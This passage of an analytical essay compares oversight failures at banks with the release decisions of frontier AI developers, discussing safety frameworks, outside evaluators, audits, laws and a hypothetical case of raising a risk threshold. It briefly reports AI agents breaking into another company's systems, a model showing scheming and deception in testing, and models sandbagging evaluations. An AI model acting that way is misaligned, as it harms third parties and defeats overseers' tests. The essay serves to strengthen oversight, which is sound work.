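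The new rules on risk committees did not prevent the Archegos loss either. Credit Suisse's American business had a risk committee that was subject to them. The Federal Reserve later found that the bank had failed to correct breaches of its internal risk controls. It imposed penalties in July 2023, more than two years after the loss. UBS owned the bank by then and had to pay them.

### A supervisor that did not insist

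The Federal Reserve noticed the weaknesses at SVB and objected to them in writing, but did not make the bank change course in time. In its April 2023 review, the Fed blamed SVB's leaders for failing to "manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk" and admitted that its supervisors had been too slow. Wishnick notes that the Fed took no enforcement action against the bank or any of its directors, although it had the power to.

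After SVB failed, the FDIC went to court seeking $1.7 billion in a case that includes the bank's former officers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026). In February 2026 a judge ruled that the officers could be liable for ordinary negligence. California law protects directors more strongly, so the directors who approved SVB's risks on its committee face less legal risk than the managers who proposed them.

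Requiring banks to create a risk committee or appoint a CRO has the least evidence behind it of the possible reforms. Banks that had to set up a risk committee became no safer than the others, and only four had to appoint a CRO, which is too few to show whether the officer helped. Some evidence supports choosing committee members who understand risk, but SVB's experienced committee still agreed to recalculate a limit the bank had broken.

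The case for a supervisor who acts is harder to test, because nobody can rerun SVB with a tougher one. The Gujarat experiment offers some support, since the plants that reduced pollution were mostly those the regulator was likely to punish. SVB also had time to change, because it broke the limit in April 2022, eleven months before it failed, and still had hedges then. Keeping them and stopping payments to the parent company would have reduced that year's profit, so the bank was unlikely to do this without an order.

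## Who holds comparable positions when an AI model is released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Before a company releases one, its internal safety staff test whether the model could, for example, escape human control, break into well-protected computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Their job is much like a CRO's. Outside evaluators, which may be private organisations or government bodies, test some of the same models and are the nearest equivalent to auditors. Neither group has the power PwC had at AIG, which could not easily ignore its auditor because it needed the auditor's signature by a fixed date.

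### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out its procedure in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model's level in one of these abilities is "High" if the model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it opens up a route with no precedent.

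Staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds they chose in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which decides whether the model has reached High or Critical or needs closer study. If the model has reached High, the group receives a second report on the planned safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring what users ask it to do. The group can then ask for more tests, or recommend release, stronger safeguards or different conditions.

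The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

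Suppose the tests show that a model gives beginners real help with a dangerous pathogen, and that the safeguards stop 90 percent of such requests. The group recommends waiting two months for a better filter. The chief executive can accept the risk from the remaining 10 percent and release the model that afternoon. The group's formal authority therefore resembles that of the CROs who could advise against a transaction but not halt it.

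The group's best hope would then be the board, which can reverse a decision and whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework describes those reports as coming from OpenAI's leadership, whose decision the committee would be reviewing. Although any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through a separate procedure, it does not give the advisory group a regular meeting with the committee. Cathcart depended on management in the same way at Washington Mutual.

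The committee is formally stronger than a typical bank's risk committee. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its authority covers safety and security across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on AI testing for the US government, is joining. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Bank directors had no such rule, though its value depends on directors learning of a dispute in time.

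OpenAI can also relax its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and announce the change. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Countrywide attached no such conditions when it matched its competitors' loans. OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

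A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the older framework sets out who makes which decisions. Material changes to the newer document go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish them within 30 days.

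In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the older framework. Agents can do this kind of damage before any customer has access to them, so a check that begins shortly before release may come too late. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined separate precautions for each stage: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring while employees use a model, and protection against misuse once the public has it.

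### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its main internal checker, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal power. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the relevant decisions to train or deploy a model needed the officer's approval. The officer and the chief executive together judged whether the model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share these decisions and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

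An officer who must approve a release has more power than one who only advises, at least if the chief executive cannot easily replace them. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, held this post in 2025. A founder has more standing than most bank chief risk officers had and would be much harder to leave out of meetings. But a founder also owns part of the company and gains from its growth.

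Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, relied on committees. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it planned to make a model with certain dangerous abilities generally available only after a corporate governance body accepted the argument that the model was safe. The framework listed three internal councils as examples of such bodies. It did not identify one person who could stop a release, or explain what would happen if a product executive disagreed with a council. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much power the councils have, just as they could not tell from a CRO's title how much power the CRO had before 2008.

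### Outside evaluators

A listed bank had to have an auditor, but an AI developer mostly decides for itself whether to invite an outside evaluator. OpenAI promises to work with outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". In its 2026 document, it says only that it "may" seek outside experts' input. The outsiders' findings go to the Safety Advisory Group as evidence, so a bad result does not by itself delay a release.

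METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, has been among the most prominent private evaluators. It has said that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they gave it free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies, because it can test unreleased models only with their permission. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had access to the model for four weeks before release. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, a condition it had not accepted for its other published reports. A bank could dispute the wording of its auditor's opinion but had no right to approve the text.

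OpenAI has since given some evaluators more access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring and model behaviour from a secure site inside the company. The protocols rightly cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. The cooling-off periods address the problem that arose when Signature Bank hired its CRO from KPMG. Talking to employees could matter even more. Ernst & Young learned the size of Repo 105 by interviewing Matthew Lee, and testing a finished model would never reveal that a worried engineer had asked for a delay.

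Government evaluators have a different weakness. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are publicly funded, so no developer can threaten their income. In late 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. But the companies had given them access voluntarily. Unlike a bank dealing with its supervisor, a developer that disliked the results could have refused the next request.

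*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, chaired by former SEC head Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

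These positions look a lot like those at banks in 2007. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. AI auditors also don't yet have an equivalent of the accounting rules that bank auditors use to check the books. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met them even if they were very low.

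### What the law requires

American law on frontier models comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that describes, among other things, how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within a day if it threatens lives. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies of that size. The law does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator or to wait for anyone's approval.

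SB 53 does more for internal safety staff. A company may not punish an employee responsible for assessing or managing critical risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share the reports with their directors and officers at least once a quarter. Cathcart and Moore would have benefited from a rule like this. The law protects employees who tell someone outside the management chain, but not if they go to a newspaper.

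Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

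The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission enforce this with fines from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched and found nobody suitable. This requirement is much firmer than the "may" in OpenAI's own document. The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for each risk. A 2025 METR document that follows the Code's structure has headings on independent assessors, adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture".

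But under the Code, too, the developer rather than the evaluator decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which can object or investigate.

American developers may already need more permission than the law requires. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a proposal to require approval before a release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. An informal arrangement can work quickly, but the next administration can easily drop it, and a company that disagrees with a decision may have no clear way to appeal.

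### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, they differ mainly in who would do the testing and how binding the rules would be:

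| Bill | Who would test models | What a release would require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change the position of outside evaluators the most. Government staff would work inside each company and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so an outsider's findings would have major consequences for the first time. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models grew more capable and require a certain level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took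 against other people.

These evaluators would resemble bank supervisors more than auditors, and the Federal Reserve was slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, which is a reason for caution. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

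### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made the best-known recent complaint from inside a developer. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

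Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several independent safeguards keep one mistake from becoming a disaster, and he did not think new laws alone would achieve this.

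OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could also cite its decisions that autumn to pause the training of its most advanced models, warn more than 100 institutions about rogue agents and hold back a new model after tests revealed safety problems. The News International reported that OpenAI had cancelled this model, while Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) described a delay, and either would have cost the company revenue.

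Robinson clearly took the first step of resistance, noticing what he considered a serious problem. He also told people outside the management chain, though publicly and as he left, when he could no longer influence a launch from within. It is unclear whether he took the second and fourth steps. None of these reports identifies a release that he asked OpenAI to stop, the person he asked or the answer he got. Vanasek's memo of September 2004, by contrast, shows what he warned Washington Mutual about and when. Drafts of the 12 safety reports might show whether someone softened a finding before a launch, but OpenAI has no obligation to publish them.

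OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, and the public accounts do not show whether these researchers had raised any safety concern.

### OpenAI's disappearing safety teams

Robinson was far from the first to leave. In 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Next Web. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to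 doing it.

OpenAI closed a successor team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July, days before news that Johannes Heidecke, who ran the company's safety systems, was also leaving. Gizmodo reported that Heidecke's teams went to Mia Glaese, a vice president who also headed alignment work (making models behave as intended), and that another manager became interim head of safety systems.

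The Financial Times then reported that in July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. The company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The disagreement matters because the Safety Advisory Group depends on other staff for its evidence. If fewer people test a model, or if they report to someone responsible for launching it, the group may never learn of a problem.

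Reorganisations are poor evidence about pressure, however. Moving safety staff into research teams could make them easier to overrule, or it could let them influence a model while its designers can still change it. Leike's statement is better evidence because it describes priorities he had seen from a senior position, but he too published no record of a particular decision.

### When a developer accepted bad news

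At AI companies, as at banks, successful objections attract less attention than resignations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of the rating, OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent.

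In this case somebody at OpenAI noticed a danger and the company accepted an expensive conclusion, which is more than the risk function at UBS achieved before mid-2007. Outsiders cannot tell, however, whether the safety staff had to fight for the rating. The rating also had some commercial value, because customers could take it as a sign that Astra was exceptionally capable.

The clearest case of an outside evaluator objecting involves Anthropic. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice that May in the report released with the finished model. It said it had seen similar problems, traced many of them to a training mistake, and largely fixed them before release.

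Apollo noticed the problem and objected, and the public learned of its objection, which is a better record than most bank auditors had. It is doubtful that the objection changed the decision, because Anthropic had found the same fault and might have fixed it anyway. Apollo was also criticising an unfinished version. A harder test would be for an evaluator to advise against releasing a finished model that had a launch date, when a rival was about to release its own.

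This evidence is much more limited than the internal e-mails and audit papers that the examiners of Lehman and New Century could read. For the AI episodes, it consists of essays by people who had left the companies, short company replies and documents that the developers chose to publish. Most of the episodes involve OpenAI, which may have more conflict than its rivals or may attract more reporters.

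Better evidence probably exists, because OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. An investigator with the power to demand these records could find out which releases the group had doubts about and what the chief executive did next.

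## How far the bank record applies to AI release decisions

The case for expecting trouble at AI developers is an argument by analogy with three premises:

1. A bank appoints and can dismiss its CRO, and it chooses and pays its auditor. An AI developer has similar power over its internal safety staff and its outside evaluators.
2. In both industries, an objection costs the firm revenue now, while the harm it would prevent may come much later or never.
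3. These two features explain why the checks at banks failed.

If the premises are true, the checks at AI developers will probably fail in similar ways, unless AI differs from banking in a way that reduces the pressure on them. The first two premises hold up fairly well. The third is only partly true, and some differences between the industries reduce the pressure while others increase it.

### Who has power over the checkers

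The position of safety staff inside an AI company closely resembles that of a bank's chief risk officer (CRO). OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule it, much as Washington Mutual's chief executive could overrule Cathcart and eventually fired him. Safety staff also started with less formal support than CROs have. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no public sign that the leading developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit department, all standard at large banks today.

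The comparison with banks is weaker for outside evaluators, because they may not need the developer's money. But even evaluators that take no payment, such as METR, need access to unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them that access.

Control over access could give a developer even more influence over an evaluator than fees gave a bank over its auditor. A big audit firm that lost one bank still had many other clients, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator whose fees came equally from five frontier developers would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit for this reason,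 which would mean accepting more dependence than accountants do. Still, Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, so dependence on access does not always stop an evaluator from objecting to a release.

### What an objection costs

A developer that delays a launch gives up sales immediately and may lose customers to a rival, roughly the position Charles Prince described at Citigroup. Developers also set their own danger thresholds, as banks set their own risk limits, and can revise them. Schuett points out that pausing a model would be so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

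The pressure is more concentrated in AI than it was in banking. A bank approved many deals a year, so a CRO who lost one argument could win the next. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so each objection to a release threatens a large part of its income. But directors can follow a few big decisions more easily than hundreds of small ones.

### Whether dependence caused the failures at banks

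Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. That fairly describes KPMG's work at New Century, where the lead partner feared losing the client, but it is too strong for the industry as a whole. PwC missed the fraud at Colonial Bank, where it had no disagreement to back down from, and it stood up to AIG even though AIG was paying it. Risk officers at UBS sincerely believed that the bank's CDOs were safe. Auditors and risk officers are more likely to give way when they depend on the firm they check, but many of the worst failures at banks had another cause.

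Better support for the third premise comes from outside banking. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects similar findings from other industries. Car owners who can choose an emissions-testing station favour lenient ones, and stations that fail cars lose customers. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. These businesses have little in common except the relationship between checker and client, so AI would probably have the same problem.

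The problem of mistaken beliefs applies to AI release decisions too. Safety staff and outside evaluators come from a small pool of experts and rely on many of the same tests, so if those tests miss a dangerous ability, both groups will probably miss it.

### Evaluators have less legal power than auditors

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in fields from organic food to nursing homes. All 13 gave the auditor some access to confidential information. Wherever a company chose and paid its own outside auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. Most AI evaluators have no right of access and no accreditation.

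AI evaluators also lack common standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems built from several components, found that more than half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor and that about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. PwC could reject AIG's adjustment because AIG had no market evidence for it. An AI evaluator who thinks a safeguard is too weak usually has no comparable standard to cite, so the developer can treat the objection as a difference of opinion.

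Investors could also sue auditors for keeping quiet. An evaluator that says nothing about a dangerous model mainly risks its reputation. Without access rights, standards or much liability, the outside check on an AI developer is weaker than the one on a bank. That is discouraging, since KPMG had all three at New Century and Silicon Valley Bank, and both companies still failed.

AI evaluators have two advantages over bank auditors. First, an evaluator can describe what it tested and what worries it, if its contract allows, instead of signing a standard opinion. Second, an evaluator has less reason to fear that an honest warning will cause the disaster. A public warning about a bank could start a run, but warning that a model is good at hacking does not make it more capable, although the details might help criminals.

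### Testing a model before its release

Bank auditors mostly saw a risk after the bank had taken it, but AI evaluators can test a model before the public has it. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is probably the best reason to hope that AI evaluators will achieve more than bank auditors did.

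But a check before release also comes when the firm is most impatient. Boeing needed approval before it could sell the 737 MAX, and the American aviation regulator had delegated so much of the work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39 percent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

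A finding also goes out of date faster in AI than in accounting. A bank's 2007 accounts cover a fixed period, but a developer may retrain a model or connect it to new tools a week after the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the model changes significantly, though they admit there is no agreed threshold for a significant change.

### Harm to people outside the company

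A CRO could tell a bank's owners that a bad investment would cost them money, but AI safety staff may have to ask a developer's owners to give up money to protect strangers. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in three months would earn an extra $300 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so waiting is better for society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and releasing now looks profitable.

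This makes the internal check harder in AI, but perhaps not by as much as the example suggests. Bank shareholders also passed some of their losses on to others, and having their own money at stake gave little protection when the people in charge expected to profit.

Public embarrassments do hurt the owners of AI developers. Schuett notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. Investors can see a wrong answer on launch day, but they are less likely to punish a weak safeguard that nobody has yet exploited.

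### Danger is harder to measure than leverage

An analyst can calculate a bank's leverage from two figures, although Repo 105 showed that a bank could distort one of them. Nobody has a comparable figure for how dangerous a model is. Developers test for particular abilities, and a model may have others that nobody thought to test for. A model might also deliberately perform badly when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. These uncertainties favour whoever wants to release the model, because management can always say the evidence of danger is inconclusive.

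However, some AI tests are easier to check than a bank's books. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, a second team can repeat the test to confirm the result, much as the engineers in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading. A failure to break in is much less informative, because a better-equipped team might have gotten the model to succeed.

Evaluators can often prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can rarely prove that it doesn't. This uncertainty is inconvenient for a developer that must show its model is safe, but it benefits the developer if the evaluator must show that the model is dangerous.

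### Staff who joined for the mission

Many people who work on AI safety took the job because they worry about the technology. They are probably more likely than the average bank employee to notice a problem, and more willing to object or resign over it. But the bank risk officers Vanasek, Cathcart and McMurray also had the courage to object, and they lacked the power to change the decision.

A sense of mission can also favour the company, because someone who believes the world is safer with their employer in the lead has an honest reason not to delay a launch. They may have a financial reason too. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies. They would therefore bar anyone who owns shares in a developer from leading an audit of it, but would let shareholders help if they disclosed their holdings.

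Resignations can weaken the internal check further. Suppose a safety team has ten members, and the four most worried leave over a release. The public learns something from their resignations, but the company has lost the people most likely to object, and the remaining six will find it easier to agree with management about the next release.

### Adding internal auditors

Several researchers have proposed that AI developers organise their checks as banks do. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model that became especially popular after the 2008 crisis. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create the risk and must manage it. The second is the risk and compliance staff who advise and challenge them. The third is an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. The CRO tells the directors how large a risk is, and the head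 of internal audit tells them how reliable that assessment is.

Schuett's later article describes what the third line could do at an AI developer. Internal auditors could attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company was really following its safety framework or only completing the paperwork. They could also take complaints from worried engineers to the board. Because they would be employees, the company could show them secrets that it would not show an outsider.

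Schuett reports many criticisms of the three lines of defense model. Arndorfer and Minto argue that banks rewarded the first line for profits, and that the second was often too close to the first and too unskilled to challenge it. Others say that when several people share responsibility, nobody takes it. In a 2021 survey, 96 percent of financial institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had adopted the model, yet Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Schuett also cautions that results from other industries might not apply to AI.

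Lehman's experience supports the critics, because its internal audit department found no material issues when it investigated Matthew Lee's allegations. Schuett accepts that management can capture internal auditors and recommends using outside auditors as well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how a company could staff the department while protecting both its secrets and the auditors' independence.

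Raji and colleagues are more suspicious of internal checks. They cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, a technology that later became central to its products. Schuett answers this kind of objection by arguing that outsiders may lack context and usually see a company at only one point in time. Both criticisms are valid. Internal auditors would be most useful where outsiders have no access, but a board should not treat internal approval as independent evidence.

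### Making outside audits more like financial audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the whole company, including its records and staff, and not just its models. They propose four levels of audit, depending on how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company hides |
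| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Carelessness and selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and, in the near term, the second for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought nobody could yet carry out the two highest levels. The costs are low for companies that earn billions, so a shortage of qualified auditors and developers' reluctance to share secrets are probably bigger obstacles than money.

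An auditor at the third level could not take payment from the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as possible sources of money, but do not choose between them because there is too little evidence. The Gujarat results support a central fund, provided someone other than the developer also picks the auditor. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to want an honest audit, but this works only for harms small enough to insure.

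Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that already assess AI models or would like to audit developers. They know the practical problems well, but their employers would benefit if more companies had to buy audits.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Raji and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2022. David Manheim and colleagues have argued for a permanent AI audit standards board, because fixed standards would soon fall behind the technology. A board like this could help an evaluator who now has no rule to cite. But it would not be enough, since the PCAOB already existed when KPMG approved New Century's accounts.

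Poor rules can make audits harmful. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) criticises New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools for giving auditors a reason to be only as independent as the law demands. The public may then trust a product because someone has audited it, even if the audit was worthless. The White House's agreement with AI companies carries the same danger while AI auditors have no common standards.

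### Letting the government do the checking

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American audit systems to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies were most involved where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Nuclear power and aviation were the clearest cases. They therefore want government staff, or experts the government appoints, to run the most sensitive tests of AI models. Private firms could check a developer's security and management under public oversight. A large country might need hundreds of public employees for this.

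Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness, so their comparison shows how governments have divided the work but not which division works best. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing certified most of its own parts. Stein and colleagues also say that private firms audit company accounts partly because accounting does relatively little harm to outsiders. Lehman's collapse makes that debatable, although the bank's investments did far more damage than its accounting.

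Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes modelling AI oversight on bank supervision rather than auditing. By law, a company would have to accept supervision before training a model above a certain size. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees. They might begin with informal advice, but they could also delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, take away a developer's licence.

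Supervisors would have a right to information and the power to act on it, both of which most evaluators lack. They could also adjust their demands as they learned more, which suits a technology whose risks nobody fully understands. Wills acknowledges that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, burden harmless work, or become too friendly with companies that pay far better than the government does, and that hackers could target the secrets supervisors collect.

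Another drawback is that supervisors can be slow to use these powers. The Federal Reserve had most of them over Silicon Valley Bank and recognised the bank's weaknesses, but still acted too slowly. A supervisor has no sales to lose, but it can hesitate to impose a definite financial loss on a company to prevent a disaster that might not happen. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and partly to avoid giving one institution too much control over AI. But their plan depends even more on a regulator willing to act, because a private auditor can report a danger but cannot stop a release.

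### Raising a threshold two weeks before a launch

Lehman had a firm-wide limit on its risk appetite, the amount it was prepared to lose in a year. According to Valukas, it raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. An AI developer could raise its own risk limits in a similar way.

Suppose a developer has promised to add stronger safeguards to any model that can break into more than 30 percent of a set of well-defended test computers. Two weeks before a launch, its new model breaks into 38 percent. The safeguards would take three months to build, and the delay would cost $300 million in sales. The head of product proposes raising the threshold to 45 percent because the test computers, unlike real companies' networks, are not monitored for intruders.

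The proposal might be right, since nobody has much experience with such thresholds and the original 30 percent may have been mostly a guess. But the company could have made the same argument a year earlier, and it did so only after seeing a score that would delay the launch. Applying the old threshold to this model and the new one to the next would be a simple way to remove the suspicion that the company proposed the change to avoid the delay.

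The internal safety staff ran the test, so they already know about the problem. They can object in writing, record the score and both thresholds, and ask the company to keep the old threshold for this launch. If the head of safety must approve each release, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to under its May 2025 policy, that person can refuse. A head of safety who only advises the chief executive needs to reach the board. Schuett notes that Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its safety policy. Such a requirement would at least bring the new threshold to the directors' attention. But the directors might hear only the head of product's case for the change unless the safety staff can speak to them directly.

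An internal auditor could find out who proposed the change, when they first had the evidence for it, and whether earlier changes had also made a release easier, without needing to know whether 30 or 45 percent was the better figure. A threshold that only moves up, like Lehman's limit, deserves suspicion even if each increase came with a plausible reason.

An outside evaluator could easily miss the changed threshold. If the developer asked it only to run the test, it would accurately report 38 percent. Even a full audit could mislead the public. Brundage and colleagues give "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment" as an example of what a level 2 auditor might conclude, and that statement is true once the threshold is 45 percent. The auditor would have to report the change as well as the result, much as American financial auditors must point out a material change in a company's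 accounting methods.

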